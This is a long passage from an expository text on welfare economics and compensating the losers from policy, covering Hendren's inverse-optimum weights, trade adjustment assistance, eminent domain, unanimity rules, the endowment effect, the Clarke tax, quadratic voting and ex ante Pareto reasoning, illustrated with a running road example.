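Here g(y) is the cost of giving a dollar to people with income y, and FE(y) is the revenue lost because people change what they earn. Hendren calculated g from US income tax returns for 2012 and earlier estimates of how strongly people respond to taxes. Near the bottom of the income distribution, g is about 1.15, because some people adjust their earnings to receive more of the earned income tax credit, a US wage subsidy for low earners. Near the top, it is about 0.65, because a tax cut leads high earners to earn more, and the tax on the extra earnings recovers part of the cost.

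It therefore takes about $1.77 from people at the top to make someone at the bottom $1 better off, since 1.15 divided by 0.65 is 1.77. Suppose Ana and Ben are near the top and Cora is near the bottom. The weighted total for the road is

130 × 0.65 − 60 × 1.15 = 84.5 − 69 = +15.5

A positive total means the government could build the road and change taxes so that everyone gained. Covering Cora's loss of 60 would cost Ana and Ben about 106, which is less than the 130 they gain. If the total were negative, the government could leave the road unbuilt and change taxes so that everyone was better off than with the road.

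The Green Book's weights, which made the road fail, estimate how much a pound is worth to the person who receives it. Hendren's weights measure how much it costs to get the money to that person, so they involve no judgment about whose satisfaction is greater. They are called "inverse-optimum" weights because they reverse the usual problem in tax theory, which is to start with a view of how much each person's gain matters and derive the best tax schedule. Hendren starts with the existing schedule and finds the weights that would make it the best one. People can use these weights without thinking that existing taxes are fair.

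Hendren also applied the weights to economic growth. Average US household income rose by about $18,300 between 1979 and 2012, with the largest gains at the top. He estimates that the increase would have been about $15,000 if the government had used taxes to spread the gains equally. The figure depends on how strongly people respond to taxes, which economists dispute, but his weights were higher for low earners than for high earners under every response he assumed.

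The method has the same weakness as the tax in the airport example. Suppose a thousand people have Cora's income, but only she lives beside the road. To compensate her through the income tax, the government would have to give each of them $60,000, or $60 million in all, for a road worth $130,000 to Ana and Ben. For such cases, Hendren proposes a stricter test, which treats everyone at a given income as if they had done as badly as the worst-affected person at that income. The road fails this test. The total of +15.5 would be correct only if everyone with the same income gained or lost the same amount.

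Liscow's objection that the taxes may never change also applies here. Hendren grants that the appeal to the Pareto principle arguably holds only when the transfers take place.

### A tax reform that offsets each loss

Hendren assumes that changing taxes does not change anyone's wage. Schulz, Tsyvinski and Werquin (2023) drop this assumption in *Generalized compensation principle*. They look for the tax reform that would return everyone to their level of welfare before a disruption, such as new technology or a surge in imports, and then ask whether the government could afford it.

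With fixed wages, the answer for a small disruption is simple:

tax cut = (1 − marginal tax rate) × income × percentage fall in the wage

The marginal tax rate is the tax on the next dollar a person earns. Suppose a worker earns $50,000 and has a marginal rate of 30 percent, and her hourly wage falls by 1 percent. She loses $500 before tax and $350 after it, so a tax cut of $350 makes up for the loss. The reform may also change her marginal rate, but a small change barely affects her welfare because she had already chosen her hours so that working slightly more or less made almost no difference to her.

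Her hours do affect other people. If lower marginal rates lead many workers with the same skill to work more, the wage for that skill falls and the wages of people with complementary skills rise. Those changes require further compensation, which changes taxes and hours again. Schulz and his co-authors solve for the reform that results once these adjustments have settled.

Suppose a disruption lowers wages only for people earning around $60,000. A large tax cut at that income alone would make marginal tax rates jump on either side of it, and people would change their hours in ways that hurt other workers. The compensating reform instead extends the tax cut to everyone who earns less, with smaller cuts at lower incomes.

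Schulz and colleagues applied their formula to industrial robots, using published estimates of the effect on US wages of adding one robot per thousand workers, roughly the increase between 1990 and 2007. Wages fell by 0.76 percent at the tenth percentile and rose by 0.06 percent at the eighty-fifth.

| Position in the wage distribution | Annual income | Tax cut with fixed wages | Tax cut when wages respond |
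|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | about $9,500 | $73 | $70 |
| 85th percentile | about $75,000 | −$33 | $58 |

With fixed wages, the better-paid worker would pay $33 more tax to help compensate the others. Once wages respond, he needs a tax cut too, because the reform leads people like him to work more, which lowers their pay. In the model, the disruption and the reform together leave the government with a deficit of $145 per person, so on these figures it could not have compensated everyone out of the winners' higher wages. This does not show that robots did more harm than good, because the estimates come from comparing areas with more and fewer robots. They therefore miss gains that reach every area, such as cheaper cars, and they also leave out the profits of the firms that own the robots.

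The formula is also less accurate for large disruptions. In a simulated shock to middle-class wages, the reform offset at least 95 percent of welfare losses when wages fell by 1 percent. That minimum dropped to about 78 percent when wages fell by 5 percent and about 53 percent when they fell by 10 percent. The reform also gives no extra help to people who lose more than others on the same income. A furniture maker whose factory closes would get the same tax cut as a nurse who earned the same salary.

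### What workers lost to Chinese imports

China's exports grew very quickly in the 1990s and 2000s, and many economists expected the harm to workers in rich countries to be modest. They thought workers who lost their jobs would find others, moving if necessary.

In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared 722 American commuting zones (groups of counties that share a labour market), some of which had specialised in goods that China began to export, such as furniture. They used the growth of Chinese exports to other rich countries to separate the effect of Chinese competition from changes in American demand. For each additional $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade, annual household wage income fell by about $549 per working-age adult, while government transfers of all kinds rose by about $58 per resident. Even allowing for children and retired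 people among the residents, the transfers replaced less than a fifth of the lost wages.

Such a comparison does not show what happened to particular workers, some of whom might have moved away and prospered. In 2014 the same economists and Jae Song used Social Security records to follow individual workers from 1992 to 2007. They compared manufacturing workers in an industry at the seventy-fifth percentile of exposure with those in one at the twenty-fifth. Over the whole period, the more exposed workers earned less, by 46 percent of one year's initial pay. In *The China shock*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson discuss such adjustment costs alongside the benefits of trade to consumers and describe them as substantial.

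In *Places versus people*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) used linked employer-employee records to follow both the workers and their home areas from 2000 to 2019. After 2010, the exposed areas more than made up for the manufacturing jobs they had lost, but the workers who had held those jobs did not, on average, recover. They were more likely than similar workers elsewhere to stop working or take lower-paid jobs outside manufacturing, and less likely to take a job in another area. The recovery in jobs came almost entirely from young adults and from immigrants taking their first American jobs.

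Anyone who judged the losses by local employment in 2019 would therefore have concluded that nobody was left to compensate. The studies compare more exposed workers with less exposed ones, so they do not measure the total effect of trade on either group. Lower prices helped nearly everyone, including both of these groups, but the lost earnings fell mostly on people without a college degree who had started with low pay.

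### Trade Adjustment Assistance

The US Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962 to compensate these workers, and rebuilt it in 1974. *Trade Adjustment Assistance Under the U.S. Trade Act of 1974* (1980) lists its goals as easing workers' transition, compensating them for their losses and reducing political pressure for protection from imports. Workers had to petition the Department of Labor as a group and show that they had lost jobs or hours because of imports or because production had moved abroad. If the department agreed, they could get retraining and extra months of unemployment pay. From 2002, workers aged 50 and over could choose wage insurance, which in its later form paid half the gap between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years.

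Workers who received help may differ from those who did not, so simply comparing their earnings would be misleading. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman 2018) instead used the department's more or less random assignment of petitions to investigators. Some investigators approved more petitions than others, so workers with similar cases got different decisions by luck. Over the next ten years, workers whose petitions succeeded earned about $50,000 more in total than they otherwise would have, but by the end of that period they no longer earned more per year. This result applies to cases in which the choice of investigator could change the decision, and the effect may have been different for workers whom every investigator would have approved.

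That is a good result for a training programme, but it may still leave much of the loss uncompensated. Someone who earned $40,000 in a factory and $30,000 afterwards loses $100,000 over ten years, so an additional $50,000 covers half. *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago in 2005, makes a similar point about other federal programmes: displaced workers lose mostly through lower pay in their next job, and the programmes had too little money to retrain them well enough to offset much of that loss.

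The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) concludes that Trade Adjustment Assistance failed to reach many of the people it was for. In the 2013 study of commuting zones, the programme accounted for only 23 cents of the $58 increase in transfers per resident, while disability benefits rose by about $8.

The programme has since closed to new applicants. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), it began to phase out on 1 July 2022 under expiry rules in a 2015 law. As of September 2026, the U.S. Department of Labor had been unable to certify any workers since that date. Petitions kept arriving, and the department's *TAA Termination Fact Sheet* (2025) reports that 1,147 of them, covering 192,296 workers, were awaiting investigation in March 2025. A bill before the U.S. Congress in March 2026 would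 repeal the expiry rules.

Compensation that depends on later legislation can lapse while the policy that caused the losses continues. A worker who accepted freer trade in 1974 because of the promised help could not withdraw that acceptance in 2022.

### Compulsory purchase of land

Governments pay more reliably when they take land. The US Constitution requires "just compensation", and courts usually award the market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. The losers are easy to identify, and an appraiser can estimate the price from nearby sales.

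But market value is often less than the lowest price the owner would accept. People willing to sell at the market price have often done so already, and those who remain tend to value their homes more highly. Suppose three neighbouring houses would each sell for $300,000, and the owners would accept $300,000, $340,000 and $450,000. If each is paid market value, the first owner is no worse off, but the second loses $40,000 and the third loses $150,000. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court accepted losses of this kind as part of the burden of citizenship.

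Some governments add a premium. Michigan's constitution has required at least 125 percent of market value for a person's main home since 2006, and England adds a "home loss payment" of 10 percent, within limits. Michigan's rule would pay each of the three owners 375. The first would gain 75 and the second 35, while the third would still lose 75. A higher premium would help her, but it would also give the other two more than they need. (Letting owners name their own price would invite them to hold out for more.)

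Owners do not always get even the market value. Patricia Munch's *An Economic Analysis of Eminent Domain* (1976) found that under urban renewal in Chicago, owners of cheap properties tended to get less than market value, while owners of expensive ones tended to get more. A likely reason is that fighting an offer in court costs nearly as much for a small house as for a large one, so it pays only when a lot of money is at stake.

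Cora keeps her house, so these rules would not cover her. But in England and Wales, the Land Compensation Act 1973 lets homeowners claim for the fall in their property's value caused by noise from a new road. If the road lowered the value of her house by 25, she could claim 25 of the 60 she needs. If she rented the house by the month, she could claim nothing for the same noise, because she would have no property value to lose.

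### Losses that money does not restore

Sometimes no payment would be enough, as for the bereaved father in DeMartino's example. In other cases a payment might have been enough but cannot reach the person who lost. A government can pay a dead worker's family, but that compensates them for their own loss, not his. Payments can also come too late. Autor and colleagues cite studies that link Chinese import competition to higher mortality and to more children growing up in poverty. If a laid-off mother receives full back pay when her son is twenty-five, he has still grown up poor.

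In 1989 the philosopher Robert Goodin distinguished compensation that lets people pursue the same ends as before from compensation that offers them other ends instead. A wheelchair and a ramp help someone who has lost the use of his legs to get to work and see his friends. A free holiday might make him equally satisfied overall, but it gives him something different from what he lost. A test based on willingness to accept treats the two alike if he is indifferent between them. Goodin thought governments should be more reluctant to impose losses that they can make up for only in the second way.

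This seems to justify caution, but not a ban. People often choose to give up one good thing for another, as Cora did when she took 80 and put up with the noise. The difficulty is greater when someone else makes the exchange for them and they lose something central to their lives.

The United States took the Black Hills of South Dakota from the Sioux in 1877. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million, most of it interest. The Sioux tribes refused the money because accepting it would have meant giving up their claim to the land. The award has stayed in a government account and grown to more than $1 billion.

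## Agreement as evidence of how strongly people prefer something

The Sioux tribes have refused more than $1 billion, which is strong evidence that their claim to the Black Hills is worth more to them than the money. An appraiser could not have learned this from land prices alone. In *Positive Economics, Welfare Economics, and Political Economy* (1959), the American economist James Buchanan argued that outsiders can never know in advance how much people value something, so the only way to learn whether a policy is a Pareto improvement is to propose it, together with any payments, and see whether everyone agrees.

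### Buchanan and Wicksell on unanimity

Economists who use the Kaldor-Hicks test have to estimate what each person gains or loses. Buchanan objected that this assumes they can read other people's preferences. In the 1959 article (also published in Czech in his *Politika očima ekonoma*, 2017), he said that someone is better off in B than in A if she chooses to move from A to B when she could have stayed. An economist can only hypothesize that everyone would accept a certain package of policies and payments. Unanimous agreement confirms the hypothesis. If anyone refuses, the hypothesis is wrong, and the economist can try another package.

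Buchanan compared the economist to a doctor who prescribes a treatment and tries another if the patient stays ill. He admitted that the comparison can mislead. A doctor can check whether the fever has gone, but Buchanan accepted only agreement, not a rise in national income, as evidence that an economic policy had worked.

On this view, full compensation is whatever set of payments gets everyone to agree. Buchanan required it because "only through the compensation device can appropriate criteria for 'improvement' be discovered" (quoted in Students For Liberty, 2024). The payments are meant to reveal preferences, and he denied that he was trying to protect the existing distribution of wealth. He argued that even a tax on the rich could win unanimous support, because a rich person may be willing to help the poor provided that everyone equally rich does the same.

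His test covers only changes that a group makes deliberately, such as new laws. He thought that compensating everyone who loses from new technology or changing tastes would destroy the market system. The test also cannot settle most lawsuits. Glick and Lozada point out that US federal courts hear only real disputes, so a ruling leaves somebody worse off.

Buchanan took the idea from the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell, who in 1896 proposed that parliament vote on each item of spending together with the taxes to pay for it. Suppose a project costs 90 and is worth 60, 30 and 15 to three people. If each pays 30, the third person loses 15 and votes no. If they pay 50, 26 and 14, all three gain. Wicksell believed that if a project was worth more than its cost, people could always, in theory, divide the cost so that everyone gained. According to Thomas (2023), in *Knut Wicksell*, Wicksell called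 failure to find such a division the "sole possible" proof that the project was not worth the money.

In practice, Wicksell accepted approximate unanimity as a reasonable alternative, because he worried that a small minority would use its veto to obstruct. He also wanted very high inheritance taxes, so that people would bargain from more equal positions. Thomas writes that Wicksell, unlike Buchanan, expected his rule to make government do more, because people would stop opposing useful schemes once they were sure they would never pay more than they had agreed to.

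Failure to reach agreement is weaker evidence of what people prefer than Wicksell and Buchanan thought. Buchanan's example is a power station whose smoke harms the people living nearby. They could pay a tax to cover the cost of cleaner equipment, and if no such deal can win everyone's support, he concludes that the economist was wrong about the harm. But the neighbours might reject the deal because they have no money to pay the tax, even if the smoke keeps them coughing all night.

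### What an accepted offer reveals

When Cora accepts the road in return for 80, she shows that she prefers this package to the alternatives she thinks she has, but not by how much. A series of offers gives more information. If she refuses 50 and accepts 60, her willingness to accept is more than 50 and no more than 60. If she also refuses 55, it is between 55 and 60. Similarly, when Ana agrees to pay 65, she shows that her willingness to pay is at least 65.

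This works only if Cora treats each offer as the last. If she expects 80 to follow, she will refuse 60 even though 60 would be enough. Experimenters avoid this problem by drawing the payment at random. Cora would first write down the smallest payment she would accept. If the payment drawn is at least that large, the road goes ahead and she receives the amount drawn. Otherwise, the road isn't built and she receives nothing.

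Suppose her true figure is 60. If she writes 90 and the draw is 75, she misses a deal that would have left her 15 better off. If she writes 40 and the draw is 50, she must accept a deal that leaves her 10 worse off. Her figure determines whether she gets the deal but not what it pays, so she does best to write 60. This method lets researchers measure how strongly people prefer something without guessing who is bluffing, though a council is unlikely to decide on a road by lottery.

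Even an honest figure measures only how strongly someone prefers something relative to money, so Cora might accept 20 for the same noise if she lost her job and needed the money more. Bad alternatives have a similar effect. A man who takes a dangerous job because he can find no other shows that he prefers it to having no income, so banning the job and doing nothing else would make him worse off by his own preferences. But his acceptance is poor evidence that he doesn't mind the danger, since he might leave if someone offered him the same pay for safer work.

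People can also agree to something they have misunderstood. Cora signed without knowing about the lorries at four in the morning, so her agreement was evidence of her preferences about the road she imagined. Agreement under pressure can also mislead. Suppose the council threatens to stop collecting her rubbish unless she signs for 5. If she signs, she prefers the road with 5 and rubbish collection to no road and no collection. But she is worse off than at the baseline, where she has quiet and the council collects her rubbish.

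The amount someone names also depends on who has the legal right to decide. Cora would ask for 60 if Ana and Ben needed her consent for the road, but would offer only 20 if she had to pay to stop it, because she can't raise more. Experimenters have found large gaps between what people ask for and what they offer, even for things that anyone could afford.

### Coffee mugs and lottery tickets

In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (1990), Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler describe giving coffee mugs to half of 44 students at Cornell University and letting them trade with the other half. The campus shop sold the mugs for about $6. Since the researchers handed out the 22 mugs without regard to who liked them, about 11 should have changed hands, but no more than four did in any of the four rounds of trading. The median owner wanted $5.25, while the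 median buyer would pay no more than $2.25 to $2.75.

The students had first traded tokens redeemable for fixed amounts of cash. The number of sales in those rounds was close to the prediction, so the students seem to have understood how the market worked.

Another experiment tested whether buyers felt poorer than owners. Some students received a mug and named a selling price. Others, called choosers, received no mug but decided at each price whether they would rather have a mug or the money. Sellers and choosers were therefore both choosing between a mug and cash. The median seller wanted $7.12, the median chooser $3.12, and ordinary buyers would pay $2.87. Kahneman and his colleagues called this the endowment effect, meaning that people value a thing more once they own it. They explained it by loss aversion, the tendency for losses to matter more to people than equal gains.

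Reviews confirm that the gap is common and varies with the good. John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell reviewed 45 studies in 2002 and found that willingness to accept was on average about seven times willingness to pay. A few very high ratios can pull up this average. In 2014, Tuba Tunçel and James Hammitt used a geometric mean, which such ratios affect less, and found a ratio of about 3.3 across 76 studies. Both reviews found smaller gaps for ordinary goods than for things people rarely buy or sell, such as clean air. Quiet on Cora's street is also something people rarely buy or sell.

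Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler argued in 2005 that the gap reflects misunderstanding more than preference. People are used to asking for more than they would accept and offering less than they would pay, and may do so out of habit even when it can't help them. When Plott and Zeiler explained the random-price method carefully, gave their subjects paid practice with it and kept answers anonymous, the gap for mugs disappeared.

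Andrea Isoni, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden repeated the procedure in 2011. They too found no clear gap for mugs, but a gap remained for lottery tickets. Training can apparently remove the gap for some goods but not others. The dispute about causes matters less to a council than to psychologists, because the council will be asking people who have never put a price on noise and have had no practice rounds.

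*Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept Are Probably Less Correlated Than You Think* (2017), by Jonathan Chapman and colleagues, reports a further difficulty. They surveyed a representative sample of 3,000 American adults, with real money at stake, about what they would pay for a lottery ticket and what they would accept to give one up. People who would pay more for a ticket had a slight tendency to demand less to give one up. In earlier experiments with university students, the correlation between the two amounts was positive but weak, at about 0.15 to 0.2.

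Chapman and colleagues' result suggests that, at least for lotteries, a council can't calculate people's selling prices from their buying prices or the reverse, as it could if everyone's selling price were three times their buying price. The people who seem to care most when asked what they would pay may also be different from those who seem to care most when asked what they would accept, so the council may not be able to tell who cares most from either figure.

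Because of this gap, a rule of unanimous consent also favours whatever already exists. When the road was worth only 40 to Ana and Ben together, they could not pay Cora enough to accept it. If the road had already existed, she could not have paid them enough to agree to its removal. By Wicksell's reasoning, the first failure proves that the road is not worth building, and the second proves that it is not worth removing.

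### Holdouts

Suppose a developer needs ten plots of land for a project worth 130 to him. Each owner would lose 5 by selling, so the total loss is 50, which leaves a gain of 80 to share. If he pays each owner the same amount, any price between 5 and 13 leaves everyone better off. But if each owner demands 15, the developer would have to pay 150, so the project fails even though all eleven people could have gained.

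The owners have good reason to ask for high prices. The project needs every plot, so each owner can try to capture most of the gain. If nine of them agree to sell for 6, the tenth can hold out for up to 76. If the developer has already paid the nine and can't use or resell their plots without the tenth, the last owner can ask for almost 130, so everyone would like to sign last. A contract that takes effect only when all ten have signed protects the developer from paying for useless land, but each owner can still ask for too much.

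Buchanan recognised this danger and replied that an owner who turns down fair compensation risks never getting such an offer again. That gives her a good reason not to hold out for more if she thinks her refusal will end the project, but a weaker one if she expects the other nine to make up the difference or the developer to come back next year.

Private buyers of land often keep their plans secret. In the 1960s, Walt Disney's company bought more than 27,000 acres in Florida through companies with unrelated names so that owners would not know they were selling land for a theme park. A council that has to publish its plans can't do this, which is one reason governments take land by compulsory purchase.

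Holding out also makes refusals hard to interpret. An owner who turns down 12 may lose 14 by selling, or she may lose only 5 and be hoping for 15. The developer can't tell which, because only the owners know what they would lose. If he knew that everyone's loss was 5, he could offer each of them 8 and refuse to negotiate.

### Two impossibility theorems

One might hope that a cleverer way of bargaining would solve the problem. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983), Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that none can solve it completely, even with one buyer and one seller. Suppose that each knows only their own value for the thing on sale, that the two values are independent, and that the ranges of possible values overlap, so that nobody can be sure beforehand that a sale is worthwhile. Then no procedure can meet all of these conditions:

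- The sale happens whenever the buyer values the thing more than the seller does, and only then.
- Each person does best by reporting their value honestly, if the other does so too.
- Each person, knowing their own value, expects to do at least as well as by refusing to take part.
- Nobody outside has to put in money.

We can see why by leaving Ben aside and letting Ana buy Cora's consent to the road. Ana's value is 100 and Cora's is 60. Ana will try to understate her value if that lowers the price she pays. The procedure can remove this temptation by charging her the lowest value she could have reported and still got the road, which is Cora's 60. Cora will try to overstate her value if that raises what she receives. The procedure can remove this temptation by paying her the highest value she could have reported without losing the sale, which is Ana's 100. But then it collects 60 and pays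 out 100, so somebody else has to supply the missing 40.

The shortfall equals the whole gain from the deal. Other procedures can reduce it by making honesty less rewarding or by calling off some worthwhile deals, but Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no procedure can eliminate it and still meet the other conditions. If the two values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, the best procedure without outside money allows a sale only when the buyer's value is at least 25 above the seller's. It achieves 27/32 of the possible gain, about 84 percent. Ana at 100 and Cora at 60 would reach a deal, but they wouldn't if Ana's value were 80.

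With two people, the loss of possible gains is tolerable, but George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite proved in 1990 that it can become almost total in a large group if every member has a veto. Suppose a project is worth 13 for each owner affected, and each owner is equally likely to lose 5 or 15, an average of 10. With a thousand owners, the total gains are almost certain to exceed the total losses.

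An owner who loses 5 can claim to lose 15. Among a thousand people, her claim hardly changes the chance that the project goes ahead, so she risks almost nothing by exaggerating. The developer therefore has to pay nearly everyone close to 15, but he has only 13 for each of them. As the group grows, the chance that the project is worthwhile approaches one, yet the chance that it goes ahead falls toward zero under any procedure that respects the vetoes and needs no outside money.

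An appeal to fairness or a developer's patience might persuade a lone holdout. Neither helps much in a large group, where the trouble comes from each person having so little effect on the result. Wicksell's parliament avoids some of this trouble by having a few hundred representatives bargain for millions of citizens, but the representatives must guess how strongly those citizens feel. The theorems also weaken Wicksell's proof, because we should expect a large group to fail to reach unanimity whether or not the project is worth its cost.

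### The cost of deciding and the cost of being outvoted

Buchanan reached a similar conclusion with a simpler argument. In *The Rule of Unanimity* (Econlib), a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), he and Gordon Tullock still held that only unanimous agreement can confirm that a particular change is a Pareto improvement, but they denied that a group should therefore require unanimity for every decision.

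Buchanan and Tullock weigh the time and effort spent on reaching a decision against the harm a person can expect from decisions made over her objection. The time and effort rise steeply as more people have to agree. If this were all that mattered, it would be best to let one person decide everything, as they observe in Econlib's *The Costs of Decision-Making*. The expected harm falls as more people have to agree, and under unanimity it is zero, because each person can veto anything that would hurt her.

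An example in Buchanan's essays shows how large the second cost can be. Three people decide by majority vote on three projects, each costing 99, and split the cost equally.

| | Project 1 | Project 2 | Project 3 | Total benefit | Total tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 35 | 35 | 0 | 70 | 99 |
| Person B | 35 | 0 | 35 | 70 | 99 |
| Person C | 0 | 35 | 35 | 70 | 99 |

Each project gives two people a benefit of 35 for a tax of 33, so each passes by two votes to one. After all three projects pass, each person is 29 worse off. If the three people voted on the projects as a single package, they would all reject it.

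To see how the two costs balance, suppose K members of a committee of ten must agree. Let each member's expected cost from being outvoted be 6 × (10 − K), and her share of the cost of deciding be K²/2.

| Members who must agree | Cost of being outvoted | Cost of deciding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | 0.5 | 54.5 |
| 6 | 24 | 18 | 42 |
| 10 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

The total is lowest when six must agree. If being outvoted did three times as much harm, unanimity would be best, since the total would be 58.5 even if nine had to agree. A group might reasonably let a majority decide where people park but require everyone's agreement before anyone loses a home.

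Each member compares only her own expected gains and losses, so choosing a rule requires no interpersonal comparison. Everyone may agree to a rule that lets a majority overrule some of them later, but this depends on each member not knowing whether she will be in the majority. Cora already knows how the road would affect her. Even if she accepted majority rule long before anyone proposed the road, whether she also agreed to the noise is a question about advance consent.

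### The Clarke tax

Once a group gives up the veto, it can try to measure how strongly people feel, not just how many are in favor. In 1971 the American economist Edward Clarke proposed a tax that gives people a reason to report the strength of their preferences truthfully. Everyone states what a project is worth to them, as a negative amount if they oppose it, and the project goes ahead if the total is positive. A person pays a tax only if her report changes the decision, and the tax equals what the change costs everybody else.

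For the road, the reports of +100, +30 and −60 add up to +70, so the council builds it. Without Ana's report, the total would be −30 and the council would not build the road. Her report changes the decision at a net cost of 30 to the other two, so she pays 30. Without Ben's report, the total would be +40 and the council would still build the road, so he pays nothing. Cora also pays nothing, because the council builds the road whether or not it counts her report.

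| | Value of the road | Total for the other two | Tax | Gain or loss after tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +100 | −30 | 30 | +70 |
| Ben | +30 | +40 | 0 | +30 |
| Cora | −60 | +130 | 0 | −60 |

Nobody can do better by lying. If Ana reports 20 to avoid the tax, the total falls to −10 and she loses a road that would have left her 70 better off after the tax. If Cora reports −140, she stops the road but has to pay the 130 that the other two lose, which leaves her 130 worse off instead of 60. A person's report affects her own tax only if it changes the decision.

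With the Clarke tax, the road is still a mixed change, because Cora loses 60 and gets nothing. Paying her Ana's tax of 30 would give her a reason to exaggerate her loss. If she reported −129, the total would be +1, so the council would still build the road, and Ana would owe her 99. The money therefore has to go to somebody whose report cannot affect the tax, such as another town.

People can also cheat by working together. Suppose the road is really worth only 25 to Ana and 15 to Ben, so it does more harm than good in money terms. If both report 200, the council builds it. Removing just one of their reports would still leave a total of +140, so neither report changes the decision on its own and neither person pays any tax.

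The tax doesn't settle which of Cora's two figures to use. If the council asks what she would pay to stop the road, and she answers 20, Ben's 30 is enough to get it built without Ana, so Ana pays nothing. The proof that honesty is best assumes that a person's willingness to pay equals their willingness to accept, so the gap found in experiments is a problem here too.

### Quadratic voting

Under quadratic voting, people can buy as many votes as they like, at a total cost equal to the square of the number they buy. One vote costs 1, two cost 4 and three cost 9. The economist Glen Weyl developed the system, and he and the mathematician Steven Lalley analysed how it works in large populations.

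Suppose six residents would each gain 10 if the town closed a street to cars, and four would each lose 30. Under majority rule, the street closes by six votes to four, although the losses add up to 120 and the gains to 60. Under quadratic voting, the six might buy one vote each and the four might buy three each, which would keep the street open by twelve votes to six.

The four buy about three times as many votes because each extra vote costs more than the last. The first costs 1, the second 3 and the third 5. A person keeps buying until the next vote costs more than it is worth to her. Its worth depends on how much she cares about the result and how likely one vote is to change it. If that likelihood is about the same for everyone, people who care three times as much will buy about three times as many votes. If every vote cost the same, a few people with very strong preferences could keep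 buying until they controlled the result.

In a vote among only Ana, Ben and Cora, the chance that an extra vote changes the result would differ from person to person, so their votes might not match the strength of their preferences as closely. Fraud is a danger in groups of any size. Ten votes cost one person 100, but they cost only 10 in total if ten people buy one each, or if one person buys them under ten false names. If people pay in money, the rich can afford more votes for the same strength of feeling.

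In April 2019, Democrats in the Colorado House of Representatives used quadratic voting, with tokens instead of money, to help choose among 107 bills that needed funding. Each member had 100 tokens. Casting nine votes for one bill took 81 of them, which left enough for four votes for another. The Equal Pay for Equal Work Act came first, with 60 votes.

Giving every member the same number of tokens stops richer members from buying more influence, and requiring more tokens for each extra vote on a bill discourages members from putting everything into one favourite. But tokens have no use outside the vote, so members show only how strongly they feel about one bill compared with the others. A member who cared a great deal about all 107 bills and one who was nearly indifferent to them could spend their hundred tokens in the same way.

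## Advance and hypothetical consent to risk

If Cora accepted majority rule before anyone proposed the road, she didn't know whether she would gain or lose from the majority's decisions. This kind of uncertainty can lead everyone to support a change that will benefit some people and harm others.

### A thousand people and one victim

Suppose a policy gives each of a thousand people 10 and takes 5,000 from one of them, whom nobody can identify beforehand. Each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the victim, so each has an expected net gain of 10 − 5,000/1,000 = 5. If people judge by expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities, all thousand agree to the policy. Afterwards, 999 people are 10 better off and one is 4,990 worse off.

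Now suppose a test shows beforehand that the victim will be a woman called Dora. The policy still leaves 999 people 10 better off and one person 4,990 worse off, but Dora votes against it.

The ex ante Pareto principle ranks one policy above another if the first gives everyone better prospects. By that standard, a policy that is certain to harm one person can be a strict improvement, as long as nobody knows who the victim will be. Judged ex post, by what happens to people, the same policy is a mixed change, better for some and worse for the victim. Everyone knows this in advance, because it is true whoever the victim turns out to be.

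Whether people agree also depends on how they feel about risk. Suppose they value money by its logarithm, so that each doubling of wealth is worth the same to them. Someone who owns 20,000 would accept the gamble, but someone who owns 6,000 would refuse it, because losing 5,000 would leave him with only 1,000.

Insurance removes the conflict if money can make up for the loss. If each person pays 5 into a fund and the fund pays the victim 5,000, everyone ends up 5 better off. The policy with the fund is then a strict improvement both ex ante and ex post. The conflict remains when nobody sets up such a fund, or when the victim loses something money cannot replace, such as her life.

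### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi used the ex ante Pareto principle to argue for adding up utilities. *Accounting for Ex Ante Fairness in Ex Post Welfare Assessment* (Bardier, Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2022) summarises his theorem. If a planner and the people affected all rank risky policies by expected utility, and the planner follows ex ante Pareto, she must rank policies by a weighted sum of people's expected utilities.

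The two-person case shows why. Let V(a, b) be the value the planner gives to an outcome in which the first person has utility a and the second has utility b.

1. Take a coin toss between the outcomes (a, b) and (c, d). The first person's expected utility is (a + c)/2, and the second's is (b + d)/2.
2. Each person is therefore indifferent between the toss and a certain outcome with exactly those utilities. If everyone is indifferent, the planner must be too.
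3. The planner values the toss at the average of V(a, b) and V(c, d). So V at the midpoint of any two outcomes must equal the average of V at those outcomes.
4. If the available outcomes are varied enough and V has no jumps, only a weighted sum, w₁a + w₂b plus a constant, has this property.

The theorem doesn't fix the weights, so the planner still needs interpersonal comparisons to choose w₁ and w₂. But whatever weights she chooses, she can no longer prefer an equal distribution of utility for its own sake.

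She also can't prefer a fair procedure. Adam and Saul, in the earlier example, both need the only available organ. With equal weights, giving it to Adam outright is as good as tossing a coin for it. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the toss is fairer. In *Assessing risky social situations*, Fleurbaey mentions a puzzle for planners who care about equal chances. Once Adam has won the toss, the two men's chances are unequal again, which seems to call for another toss, and so on. One solution is to keep judging their chances as they stood before the first toss.

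### Known and unknown victims

One can accept ex ante Pareto without adding up utilities. Contractualism, the moral theory associated with T. M. Scanlon, holds that an action is right if one can justify it to each person separately, so many small gains cannot combine to outweigh one person's large loss. In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) defends a version in which the strength of a person's complaint depends on her prospects before anyone knows the outcome.

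*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) presents his main example, in which a million children will die of a virus unless they receive one of three vaccines.

| | Result |
|---|---|
| Vaccine 1 | Every child survives with one leg paralysed |
| Vaccine 2 | Each child, independently of the others, has a 99.9 percent chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1 percent chance of dying |
| Vaccine 3 | 999,000 children survive unharmed, and 1,000 whom the doctors can name die |

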